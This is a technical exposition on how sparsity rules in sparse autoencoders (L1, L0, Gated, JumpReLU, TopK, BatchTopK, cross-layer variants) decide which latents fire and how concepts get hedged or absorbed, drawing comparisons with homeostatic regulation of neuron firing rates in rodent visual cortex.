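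When neurons are recorded in separate daily sessions, it is hard to be sure that a signal comes from the same neuron as the day before. In a second study, published in 2016, the group followed individual neurons continuously for more than 200 hours. According to Neuroscience News' *Sleep Suppresses Brain Rebalancing*, which Hengen supplied, individual neurons had a tightly regulated set point, and they recovered almost exclusively while the animals were awake and active. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* (Clopath, Bonhoeffer and colleagues, 2017) plots each neuron's firing rate in this experiment against its own rate before the eye was closed. The neurons' rates were below their baselines early in the deprivation and close to them again late in the deprivation.

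The reopening experiment by Torrado Pacheco and colleagues tested whether neurons recover from firing too fast. The baseline for each cell was its average rate over the 12 hours before the eye reopened. On the second day, 35 cells from 5 animals fired on average 114 percent above baseline. By the fourth day they were 2 percent above it, with a standard error of 13. Cells in the other hemisphere, which gets its input from the other eye, were 10 percent above baseline on the fourth day, with a standard error of 18. This downward correction happened during sleep, whereas the upward correction that Hengen found happened during waking.

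An average percentage change near zero is evidence that individual neurons, as well as the population mean, returned to their earlier firing rates. If two neurons that fire at 0.1 and 10 spikes per second each return to their own rate, the average change is zero. If they swap rates, the population mean also recovers, but one cell has changed by +9,900 percent and the other by −99 percent, for an average of about +4,900 percent. Torrado Pacheco and colleagues shuffled the final rates among the cells 10,000 times. In a second test, they gave each cell a rate drawn at random from the final ones. The real average lay outside the 99 percent range of both tests.

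The return was imprecise, though. Just over half of the cells ended within 50 percent of their baselines.

The shuffle rules out a random reassignment of rates, but not a correction common to the whole network. If reopening the eye had doubled every cell's rate and a shared signal had then halved them all, each cell would have returned to its original rate without having its own set point. Another of the paper's results counts against this. Cells with low baselines had risen by a larger percentage than cells with high ones (correlation −0.48), and only in the hemisphere of the reopened eye. Scaling every rate by the same factor would therefore have left the slow cells above their baselines and the fast ones below. The case for individual correction is fairly good, but this part of it rests on a moderate correlation across 35 cells.

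### Cells that fall silent

In *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) found a much patchier recovery. They used adult mice and removed one eye instead of closing it. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, so the researchers could image the same neurons through a window in the skull while the mice ran on a ball. They did this from 24 hours before the operation to 72 hours after it.

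Average activity fell and then recovered over 48 to 72 hours. But among the excitatory cells that had responded to visual stimuli beforehand, 48 percent showed no activity at 72 hours. The average activity of the other 52 percent dipped and then recovered. Barnes and colleagues call these the recovering cells, but a cell qualifies if it is active at 72 hours, however far it is from its earlier rate.

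After the loss of an eye, 48 percent of the cells became inactive, but so did 32 percent in control mice over the same period, so the loss accounts for only about 16 percentage points. Among inhibitory neurons, 65 percent were inactive at 72 hours, compared with 38 percent in controls, and those that stayed active showed no significant recovery.

Before the operation, the activity of the recovering cells was correlated with that of more cells, and more strongly, than the activity of the cells that did not recover. Most of that correlation was with other cells that would recover. The recovering cells may also have been connected differently to the rest of the network. They had not been more active before the operation, and they did not prefer different stimuli.

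Barnes and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in brain slices, using a protein that recently active neurons make to distinguish cells that had recovered from cells that hadn't. Both groups seemed to have lost inhibitory synapses, and neither showed synaptic scaling or a change in excitability. Since the same homeostatic change seemed to have occurred in both groups, Barnes and colleagues suggest that recovery also requires enough remaining input for the change to act on. A simulation in *Diverse homeostatic responses to visual deprivation mediated by neural ensembles* (Sweeney and Clopath, 2016) was consistent with this. Groups of neurons that shared non-visual input strengthened their activity after the loss of vision, and larger groups were more likely to recover fully.

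Some of the disagreement with the rat experiments may come from the recording method. Electrodes detect a neuron by its spikes, and Torrado Pacheco and colleagues analyzed only the cells they could detect for at least 80 percent of the five days. This sample could easily miss a cell that fell silent, which would still be visible under a microscope. The experiments also differed in species, the animals' ages and the type of deprivation, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

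Experiments on whole populations can't show whether every cell recovers its firing rate or some cells make up for others. Riyahi, Phillips and Colonnese (2021), in *Input-Independent Homeostasis of Developing Thalamocortical Activity*, removed both eyes from six-day-old mice. Twenty minutes later, firing in the upper layers of the visual cortex had dropped by 90 percent, and within two days it was back to normal. They recorded different animals each day, so the result fits both explanations equally well.

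### Unequal rates and a common target

The cells that Torrado Pacheco and colleagues recorded had baseline rates spanning several orders of magnitude. This spread is typical. Levenstein and Okun (2022) list firing rates among the brain quantities that researchers have described as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the median rate is 1 spike per second and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 3, about two thirds of the neurons fire between 0.33 and 3 times per second, and the most active tenth produce about 43 percent of all spikes.

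SAILnet's units overshoot a common target and also end up with widely varying rates, so the spread alone doesn't settle whether neurons share one. How far a unit's average can stray from the target depends on how long one measures. Adding up SAILnet's threshold changes, η(n − p) for a patch that draws n spikes, over T patches gives

average spikes per patch − p = (θ_T − θ₀) / (ηT)

where θ₀ and θ_T are the thresholds at the start and the end. If the threshold stays within some range, the gap between a unit's average and its target shrinks in proportion to 1/T. With a step size of 0.01 and a threshold that wanders over a range of 0.5, the average over 100 patches can be off by as much as 0.5, which is ten times SAILnet's target of 0.05. Over 10,000 patches it can be off by at most 0.005. An hour of recording is a short stretch for feedback that takes days, so unequal rates within that hour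 are compatible with a common target.

A better test is whether the cells that fire faster than others continue to do so over time. If all cells share a target rate and merely overshoot it, a cell that fires fast now should be no more likely than any other to fire fast once the feedback has had time to work. *Preconfigured, skewed distribution of firing rates in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex* (2013) describes recordings from two brain regions involved in memory and navigation. Firing rates were close to lognormal in every brain state, and the same neurons' rates correlated across these states and across familiar and new environments. This favors individual target rates, but it could also mean that slowly adapting thresholds hadn't changed much between the measurements.

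The deprivation experiments are more informative because the feedback clearly operated between the measurements. In the rats with a reopened eye, it roughly halved the average rate, and the cells ended up closer to their own earlier rates than expected by chance. If the cells shared a common target, their rates should have converged. But these recordings cover only days, so a set point that drifts over months would look fixed. Clopath and colleagues point out that measurements at only two times can't distinguish a cell that drifts from one that fluctuates around a stable preference, and the same caution applies to firing rates.

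Neurons could also have different firing rates while sharing a target for something other than spikes. For instance, if all cells maintain the same average calcium level, a cell that admits twice as much calcium per spike would settle at half the firing rate. Tien and Kerschensteiner write that how set points arise is still mostly an unanswered question.

### What carries over to dictionary learning

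These results give little support to a single target frequency for all latents in an SAE. They fit better with a separate range for each latent, or with different targets for different groups of latents, as in some SAE training methods. But a neuron returns to a rate it had before, and a new latent has no earlier rate to return to. Holding each latent to its frequency from early in training would preserve the advantage of the latents that did well early on. The experimenter has to choose the ranges on some other basis, which the experiments on neurons don't provide.

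The slowness of the feedback applies more directly to sparse autoencoders. If a threshold adjusted fully to every input, it would cancel the differences between inputs that the code is supposed to record. Partial recovery is also a useful warning, because lowering a latent's threshold far enough will make it fire, but if its direction matches little in the data, it will fire on noise.

Tien and Kerschensteiner describe homeostasis as a way to keep neural circuits from falling silent or saturating. Neurons excite one another, so a small increase in activity can cause further increases, and network models without this control can develop activity resembling epilepsy. The latents of an ordinary SAE don't excite one another, so it has no such loop to stabilize. Spikes also use energy, which gives a brain a reason to limit them regardless of what they represent. A firing rate can work well for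 both stability and energy use even if the cell's receptive field doesn't match any distinct cause of what the animal sees.

Regulation can work properly and still hold firing rates at the wrong level. Tien and Kerschensteiner describe experiments in which researchers altered neural activity in normal fruit flies during a critical period of development. The flies later had seizures, although their homeostatic mechanisms were intact. Similarly, if all of an SAE's latents meet their target frequencies, that is evidence that the feedback works, but the targets still need a separate justification.

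## How penalties and activation budgets decide which latents fire

Most SAEs for language models have no target for how often each latent fires. Their sparsity rules either penalize activations or limit how many latents can fire, and each latent's firing frequency results from that. The rules differ in how they set the threshold that a latent's score must pass and in what activation value the SAE assigns to a latent that passes it.

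### The price of firing

Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an input that contains its concept with strength a. If the latent's activation is z, the reconstruction misses a − z of the concept. An L1 penalty charges λ for each unit of activation. With the squared error halved to keep the formulas short, the cost is

½(a − z)² + λz

The slope of the loss with respect to z is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. Activations can't be negative, so the latent fires only if a exceeds λ, and its activation is then a − λ.

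An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss if the latent fires, whatever its activation. A latent that fires can therefore take the full value a, which removes the error and leaves a loss of λ. If the latent doesn't fire, the loss is ½a². Firing gives a lower loss when a exceeds √(2λ).

The table shows both rules at λ = 0.5, where the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.

| Strength of the concept | Reported under L1 | Reported under L0 |
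|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

With λ at 0.5, the L1 penalty reports the concept of strength 0.8 as 0.3, and the L0 penalty drops it. But experimenters usually choose λ to reach a particular number of active latents, so the L0 penalty isn't stricter in general. If λ is 1 under L1 and 0.5 under L0, both penalties have a cut-off of 1 and the latent fires on the same inputs. Only the reported strength differs, with a concept of strength 1.2 reported as 0.2 under L1 and 1.2 under L0. L1 can therefore produce activations barely above zero, while under L0 no nonzero activation is smaller than the cut-off.

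Published papers mostly leave out the factor of ½, so their λ has to be twice as large for the same effect.

The derivation assumes that the latent's direction doesn't overlap with those of other active concepts. If it does, those concepts add to the latent's score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a test set built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature's largest overlap with any other averages about 0.15, and features typically fire at strengths of 4 to 5. A feature firing at strength 5 therefore adds about 0.75 to the score of an absent feature with that much overlap. A cut-off below 0.75 would produce a false positive, while a higher one would also remove real firings that are just as weak.

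When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of feature firings much more variable, every type of SAE became worse at detecting whether a feature was present. They attribute this to weak firings that are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

### What shrinkage does to the inventory

L1 subtracts the same amount from every activation that passes the cut-off, an effect known as shrinkage. At λ = 0.5, a concept of strength 3 loses 17 percent and one of strength 0.8 loses 63 percent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by finding the factor that best rescaled an SAE's reconstructions. The reconstructions of L1 SAEs were too short, and became shorter as λ increased.

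An L1 penalty affects which directions an SAE learns, as well as shrinking the strengths it reports. To separate the two effects, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 SAE and trained a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in performance between the L1 SAE and one whose penalty doesn't affect the reported strengths, so the rest of the gap had to come from the directions.

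*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a similar test, which kept the same latents active on each input and recalculated their activations. This raised the activations of L1 SAEs on average, but not those of TopK SAEs, and again closed only part of the gap. The penalty apparently leads to a worse dictionary, though neither test shows which concepts differ.

Another experiment does show a difference in the reported concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, using crosscoders, which are SAEs that read two models at once. Each latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction for each model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, researchers call the latent "chat-only" and interpret it as a concept that chat training introduced.

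An L1 penalty can create chat-only latents for concepts that both models have. It multiplies a latent's activation by the sum of the lengths of its directions in the two models, so it penalizes the latent's contribution to each model separately. Suppose a concept has strength 1.5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. At λ = 0.5, the formula above gives contributions of 1.0 and 0, so the concept appears to exist only in the chat model. The L1 penalty is also the same for one shared latent as for two latents that represent the concept separately in each model.

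A limit on the number of active latents removes both incentives. An active latent can contribute to the second model without taking up another place, and using two latents instead of one takes up two places.

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders with an L0 of 100, one using an L1 penalty and the other using BatchTopK, a budget described below. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but many of them also helped explain the base model's activations. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, and these showed almost no sign of doing so. L1 crosscoders trained by another group had the same flaws, so the problems weren't specific to one training run. With the same two models and the same L0, the choice of sparsity rule changed which features chat training appeared to have added.

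### Separating detection from strength

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed the Gated SAE so that the penalty would affect whether a latent fires without affecting the strength it reports. Each latent computes two numbers from one detecting direction:

gᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

mᵢ = rᵢ eᵢ · (x − b) + c′ᵢ

The latent fires if the gate gᵢ is positive. Its activation is then mᵢ, or zero if mᵢ is negative. The factor rᵢ and the two offsets let the gate and the magnitude differ.

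The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate values. The gate also has to learn which concepts matter, but an on-off switch provides no gradient for training it. The loss therefore includes the error of a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate values alone. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error can't change the dictionary.

For an isolated latent, the gate settles at a − λ, as under ordinary L1, while the magnitude can settle at a. At λ = 0.5, the formulas therefore predict that a Gated SAE would give the concept of strength 0.8 an activation of 0.8. In experiments, Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage in their reconstructions, as predicted, and needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for comparable accuracy. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the second reconstruction train the decoder too, which supports the idea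 that some of L1's harm comes from its effect on the dictionary.

Because gᵢ and mᵢ use the same direction, gᵢ is positive exactly when mᵢ exceeds c′ᵢ − rᵢcᵢ. A Gated SAE therefore has one fixed threshold per latent, like a JumpReLU SAE, but learns it through a different loss.

### How a JumpReLU threshold moves

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which learns each latent's threshold θᵢ directly and uses an L0 penalty. The thresholds are difficult to learn because a small change in one usually has no effect. If a latent's score is 3, moving its threshold from 0.8 to 0.81 doesn't change its activation. For almost any single input, the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero.

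The average cost over many inputs does have a slope, because raising the threshold silences the few firings just above it. Let p(θ) be the density of scores at the threshold, so that a small increase δ silences a fraction p(θ)δ of inputs. For an isolated latent, each silenced firing adds ½θ² to the error and saves the charge λ. The slope is

p(θ)(½θ² − λ)

It is zero at θ = √(2λ), the L0 cut-off derived above. At λ = 0.5 the cut-off is 1, so training raises a threshold of 0.8 and lowers one of 1.2.

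Training can't observe p(θ), so it estimates the slope from a batch of N inputs, using only scores within a window of width ε centered on the threshold:

slope ≈ (1/Nε) × sum over the window of (θ × missed strength − λ)

The missed strength is the part of the input along the latent's decoder direction that the reconstruction leaves out. Suppose θ = 0.8, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, and a batch of four inputs gives scores of 0.3, 0.75, 0.85 and 3. Only 0.75 and 0.85 lie in the window. At 0.75 the latent doesn't fire, so the missed strength is 0.75 and the contribution is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.1. At 0.85 it fires, so the missed strength is 0 and the contribution is −0.5. The estimate is −0.4/(4 × 0.2) = −0.5, so the threshold rises. The exact formula gives −0.45 if half of the scores lie in a window of width 0.2.

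The input with a score of 3 has no influence on the threshold, however important the concept is in that input. The threshold depends only on whether borderline firings improve the reconstruction enough to offset the sparsity penalty. In their experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a window of 0.001, with activation vectors scaled to an average squared length of 1. They warn that a narrower window makes the estimates noisier and a wider one makes them more biased.

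The density p(θ) multiplies both parts of the slope, so a concept's rarity doesn't change where its threshold should settle. But the threshold of a rare concept moves more slowly, because fewer scores fall in the window. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire in only about a third of these experiments' 4,096-token batches.

Unlike the thresholds in Földiák's network and SAILnet, a JumpReLU threshold has no target frequency. A latent can fire on half of all inputs and keep its threshold if its borderline firings reduce the error enough.

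An L1 penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, while an L0 penalty depends only on whether it fires. Latents that fire often and strongly should therefore incur a smaller penalty under L0. On Gemma 2 9B, the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10 percent of tokens than the Gated SAEs, whose gates are still trained with an L1 penalty. The difference in penalties is a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate it.

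These very frequent latents were harder to interpret than the others. They made up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. But 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for 8 of the latents active on an average token, so even a small group can make up a noticeable share of the active latents.

### Budgets for one input or a whole batch

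TopK fixes the number of active latents at k for each input and adjusts the cut-off to match. *Priors in Time* (2025) relates this to the multipliers that enforce a constraint, as in the derivation of SAILnet. SAILnet has one multiplier for each unit, TopK has one for each input, set so that k latents are active, and BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

Under TopK, a latent can fail to fire because other latents score higher. With k = 2, a latent with a score of 1.5 fires if the other scores are 2 and 0.5, but not if they are 5 and 4. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference. A latent's top-activating examples are unlikely to reveal it, since they are inputs on which the latent scored high enough to be in the top k.

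The reverse problem occurs on inputs with few concepts. If the two highest scores are 5 and 0.2, the second latent fires even though its concept may not be present. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls requiring exactly k latents on every token "likely suboptimal" and suggests constraining the average number instead.

A fixed count, as in TopK, also works best when all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that some concepts lie along a single line while others, such as the days of the week, occupy a plane and may need more latents. TopK allows the same number of latents for both. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can use different numbers of latents, but each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so they need concepts that such a boundary can separate. In experiments on synthetic data and real models,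 they found that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit these assumptions.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) proposed BatchTopK, which removes the fixed count of active latents per input. Instead, it keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs. The table gives an example with two inputs and a budget of two latents each.

| Input | Scores | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
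|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 4, 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Second | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | 2 |

Pooling gives the first input three slots and the second input one, so the concept with strength 1.5 is dropped from the second input's code. If the directions don't overlap, the total error, measured as half the squared error, falls from 5.125 to 1.75, because omitting the concept of strength 3 had added much more error. Pooling is best for total error, but the second input's code omits a concept because of what the first input contained.

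The outcome also depends on the length of the activation vectors. If we ignore offsets, multiplying the second vector by 2.5 changes its scores to 5, 3.75 and 1.25 without changing the proportions of the concepts in it. The batch then keeps two scores from each input, and the first input loses its concept of strength 3. TopK would select the same concepts either way, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the order of its scores.

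*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes rescaling every input to length 1 before training, which would also remove the effect from BatchTopK. The JumpReLU experiments instead rescale inputs by the average length across the dataset, which preserves the differences in length between inputs.

Bussmann and colleagues measured how unevenly BatchTopK distributes its slots across tokens, but not how the distribution depends on vector length. Some tokens activated one latent and others more than 80. The marker at the beginning of a text activated very few. Because nothing comes before it, its activation vector is always the same, and a single latent can represent it. Even a very long vector needs few latents if it never varies, so length can't be the only influence on the number of slots a token gets.

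After training, an input's code shouldn't depend on the other inputs in its batch, so BatchTopK switches to one fixed threshold for all latents, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest surviving activation from each batch. In the example, that activation is 2. A trained BatchTopK SAE therefore works like a JumpReLU SAE whose latents all have the same threshold.

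Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but its reconstructions disturbed the language model's predictions more at k = 32 and 64.

### Pooling a budget across layers

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the layers of a model. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reconstruct the output of part of a layer from that part's input. A latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later layers.

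The version for Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers, allows 360 active latents per token. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the latents of all layers together instead of giving each layer an equal budget of 10. Each latent's score is its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder directions, which measures how much the latent would add to all the outputs it can reach.

The middle layers gained most of the slots. Layer 16 averaged 14.4 active latents, while the last layer averaged 0.9. Overall, the unexplained share of the variance fell only from 27.6 to 27.1 percent. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers but worsened in the last nine.

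Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active latents, although it was fairly easy to reconstruct. Early latents can contribute to many outputs, which raises their scores. Few latents in this dictionary are active in the last layer, but that count reflects the pooled budget and what earlier latents contribute there, as well as what the layer represents.

The budget in Cross-Layer TopK still applies to one token at a time, so the method needs no separate threshold after training. Zhuo and colleagues also tried pooling the budget across both tokens and layers. That version left 27.0 percent of the variance unexplained during training. On new data, with fixed thresholds in place of the pooled selection, it left 29.0 percent unexplained, and the average number of active latents fell from 360 to 289.

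The cause they identify affects rare latents most. They estimated a separate threshold for each latent by averaging its smallest surviving activation over the batches in which it fired. Suppose the cut-off is about 2 in every batch, and a rare latent fires in only three of them, with smallest activations of 6, 4 and 5. Its threshold becomes 5, which removes later activations of 3 or 4 that would have survived during training. A common latent avoids this problem because it fires close to the cut-off in nearly every batch. The single threshold in the original BatchTopK also avoids it, because the smallest activation among tens of thousands of survivors is very near the cut-off.

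### Controllers that adjust the penalty

TopK and BatchTopK let an experimenter set L0 directly during training. With a penalty, the experimenter chooses the coefficient λ and learns the resulting L0 only by training the SAE, so matching the L0 of two SAEs can take several runs. A wrong L0 can itself cause latents to mix or split concepts.

One solution is to penalize the distance from a target T:

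λ(L0/T − 1)²

The slope of this penalty, 2λ(L0/T − 1)/T, determines how strongly training discourages one more active latent. The slope is zero at the target, so if holding L0 down requires a positive slope, L0 has to settle above T, much as Perrinet's logarithmic gain stops short of its target frequency. A larger λ brings L0 closer to T.

In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs trained this way on Gemma 2 9B finished close to their L0 targets. Zhuo and colleagues used a similar penalty with JumpReLU, but L0 stalled at 452, above the target. They couldn't simply increase λ, because many latents died if L0 fell too fast. Even in the run they report, 41 percent of the latents were dead, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK versions.

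Noise can also push L0 below its target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs with random noise added to the scores and a target L0 of 256. In the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed scores below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that changes λ during training. It multiplies λ by a factor m, which starts at 1, and keeps a running average of L0. After each batch, it updates m:

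m ← m(1 + Δ) if the average is above the target

m ← m(1 − Δ) if the average is below it

Δ = 0.0003 × tanh(10 × |average − target| / target)

The hyperbolic tangent is close to its argument for small values and stays between -1 and 1, so a large error can't cause a large jump. If the target is 25 and the running average is 30, Δ is about 0.00029, and at that rate m would take about 2,400 batches to double. The training runs last about 195,000 batches. When L0 is already moving toward the target, the controller makes Δ a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting.

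Like an adaptive threshold, m accumulates past corrections, so it can stay above 1 after the error is gone. But Földiák's rule adjusts a separate threshold for every unit, while this controller adjusts one penalty for the whole SAE.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for a concept of strength 3 that occurs on 30 percent of inputs, and another for a concept of strength 0.8 that occurs on 0.1 percent. If L0 is too high, the controller might raise the effective penalty from 0.3 to 0.5. Under an L0 penalty, this raises the cut-off for isolated latents from 0.77 to 1. The latent for the weaker concept then stops firing, which lowers L0 by only 0.001. The latent for the stronger concept fires as often as before and still contributes 0.3 to L0.

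Adjusting each latent separately toward the same target would raise the first latent's threshold and lower the second's, even if the SAE ended up with the same L0.

### Strength, frequency and vector length

In this table, the first two columns after the rule follow from the formulas above when the latents' directions don't overlap and the inputs differ only in scale. The last column gives measurements from trained dictionaries.

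| Rule | Which concepts fire | Effect of a longer activation vector | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Those stronger than λ, with weak ones losing the largest share of their strength | More latents fire | Reconstructions shrink, and shared concepts can appear to be chat-only |
| Gated | Those stronger than λ, at full strength | More latents fire | Almost no shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Those stronger than √(2λ), at full strength | More latents fire | More very frequent latents than Gated |
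| TopK | The k strongest on the input, however weak they are | No change | More very frequent latents than Gated |
| BatchTopK | The strongest in the batch | The input takes slots from others | From 1 to over 80 latents per token |
| Cross-Layer TopK | The strongest across layers, weighted by how much they can write | A layer takes slots from others if only its vector grows | Middle layers gain slots and the last layers lose them |

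Once an SAE has a latent for a concept, these cut-offs apply in the same way whether the concept occurs on every tenth token or every millionth. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) criticizes BatchTopK for ignoring frequency, describing the competition for slots as an "activation lottery" in which rare but extreme activations displace steady, moderate ones. Its proposed method first selects a pool of candidate latents, which can exclude rare spikes.

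Frequency matters more when concepts compete for a latent. If a concept of strength a occurs on a fraction f of inputs, giving it a latent of its own lowers the average cost by

½f(a − λ)² under L1

f(½a² − λ) under L0

provided that a is above the cut-off. With an L0 penalty of 0.5, a concept of strength 2 on 1 percent of inputs saves 0.015. One of strength 10 on 0.01 percent saves only 0.005, although it would win a slot over the first concept whenever both were present. A dictionary with too few latents would therefore tend to favor the common concept, while the competition for slots on a given input favors the strong one.

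The formulas also show that L1 and L0 can lead to different dictionaries even with the same cut-off. For example, both cut-offs are 1 when λ is 1 for L1 and 0.5 for L0. If two equally common concepts have strengths 3 and 1.2, a latent for the stronger one reduces the loss 100 times as much as a latent for the weaker one under L1, but only about 18 times as much under L0. Weak concepts should therefore be less likely to get their own latents under L1. This prediction applies to isolated concepts, and overlapping directions could change it.

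By the same reasoning, JumpReLU and BatchTopK should behave similarly, because with isolated concepts every JumpReLU threshold settles at √(2λ), and BatchTopK also ends with one threshold for all latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on their synthetic data, the two methods' latents detected the known features almost equally well at an L0 of 20 or 25. These scores are averages, so individual latents may still differ.

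## How the chosen sparsity level mixes and splits concepts

The cut-offs in the previous section determine which latents fire once an SAE has learned its directions. The number of latents and the number that may fire at once also affect which directions the SAE learns, and can lead to hedging or absorption.

### One latent for two concepts

Suppose the activation vectors contain two concepts, A and B, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A is present on every input and B on 40 percent of them, always with strength 1. If we write each vector as (amount of A, amount of B), 60 percent of the vectors are (1, 0) and 40 percent are (1, 1).

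An SAE with one latent has to choose a single direction (u, v) of length 1. To keep the example simple, it uses the same direction for detecting and writing and has no offsets. The latent scores u on the first kind of input and u + v on the second, and the reconstruction reduces each input's squared length by the square of its score. The average error is therefore

1.4 − 0.6u² − 0.4(u + v)²

where 1.4 is the average squared length of the inputs. The error is lowest when v is half of u, so the best direction is (2, 1), rescaled to length 1.

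| Direction of the latent | Error on A alone | Error on A with B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1), rescaled | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The better latent by this measure matches neither concept. It reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 1) as (1.2, 0.6), so it includes some of B when B is absent and too little when B is present. This mixing of concepts is called hedging. A sparsity penalty on firing can't prevent it here, because the latent fires on every input whatever its direction. The latent tilts less toward rarer concepts. If B joined A on only 10 percent of inputs, the best direction would be about (9, 1).

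An offset would prevent hedging in this example. A never varies, so the offset could represent A and leave the latent to represent B. But offsets don't prevent hedging when both concepts are present only some of the time.

### Hedging in trained autoencoders

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained single-latent SAEs, with offsets, on two orthogonal features. The first feature was present on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with and without it.

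| Relation between the features | Second feature's frequency when the first is absent | Its frequency when the first is present | What the first feature's latent picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Nothing |
| Second requires first | 0% | 20% | Some of the second feature |
| Positively correlated | 10% | 20% | Some of the second feature, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 20% | 10% | A negative amount of the second feature |

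One explanation fits all four rows. The offset adds the amount of the second feature expected when the latent is inactive, and the latent adds the change in that amount when it fires. If the features are independent, this amount doesn't change, so the offset alone represents the second feature. In the experiment, it did so with strength 0.2, equal to the feature's frequency.

The L1 penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, a latent that partly detects the second feature also fires when that feature appears alone, and the penalty discourages these extra firings. Hedging causes no extra firings under strict dependence or negative correlation. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both correlated pairs, even with a weak penalty.

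Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same tokens. If the old latents had been hedging, the new latents should take over some of the content mixed into the old ones, and the old decoder directions should shift along the new ones. The researchers measured the size of that shift and subtracted what random directions would give.

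On Gemma 2 2B, hedging by this measure was much greater in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, though much less than a narrow dictionary did.

The researchers added a single latent to one SAE, and it learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This would be expected if the "rel" latent had been carrying part of the narrower concept.

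### Two latents for two concepts

Adding a second latent to the A and B example removes the need to hedge. Two different dictionaries then reconstruct every input perfectly, but the true features are still not the sparsest solution.

| Dictionary | Fires on A alone | Fires on A with B | Average number active | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A and B | 1.4 | 0 |
| A and "A plus B" | A | "A plus B" | 1.0 | 0 |

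Reconstruction error can't distinguish the two dictionaries, and any sparsity rule that rewards fewer active latents favors the second. To use the second dictionary, the latent for A must stay inactive whenever B is present, even if A is present too. An encoder can do this by computing A minus B, which is 1 when only A is present (1, 0) and 0 when both are present (1, 1). In this pattern, called absorption, the latent still writes A, so its decoder direction looks correct, but it no longer reliably detects A.

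Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that an SAE can get there gradually. Suppose B's latent also writes an amount δ of A, and A's latent detects A minus δB. On an input with both concepts, A's latent then fires at 1 − δ and B's latent supplies the rest of A. The error is zero for every δ between 0 and 1, while the average sum of activations is

0.6 + 0.4(2 − δ) = 1.4 − 0.4δ

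Each small step toward absorption therefore lowers an L1 penalty. This version lets the decoder direction for "A plus B" grow longer than 1. If training fixes the length at 1, the latent's activation has to be larger, and the sum falls from 1.4 to 1.17 instead of 1.0. A penalty that only counts active latents doesn't fall until A's latent is completely inactive.

Absorption also makes the latents mutually exclusive, because one represents "A without B" and the other "A plus B". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that this exclusivity makes the solution stable, whereas a hierarchy of a general and a specific feature is usually unstable under a sparsity objective. It treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the general latent ends up covering only what the specific latents don't.

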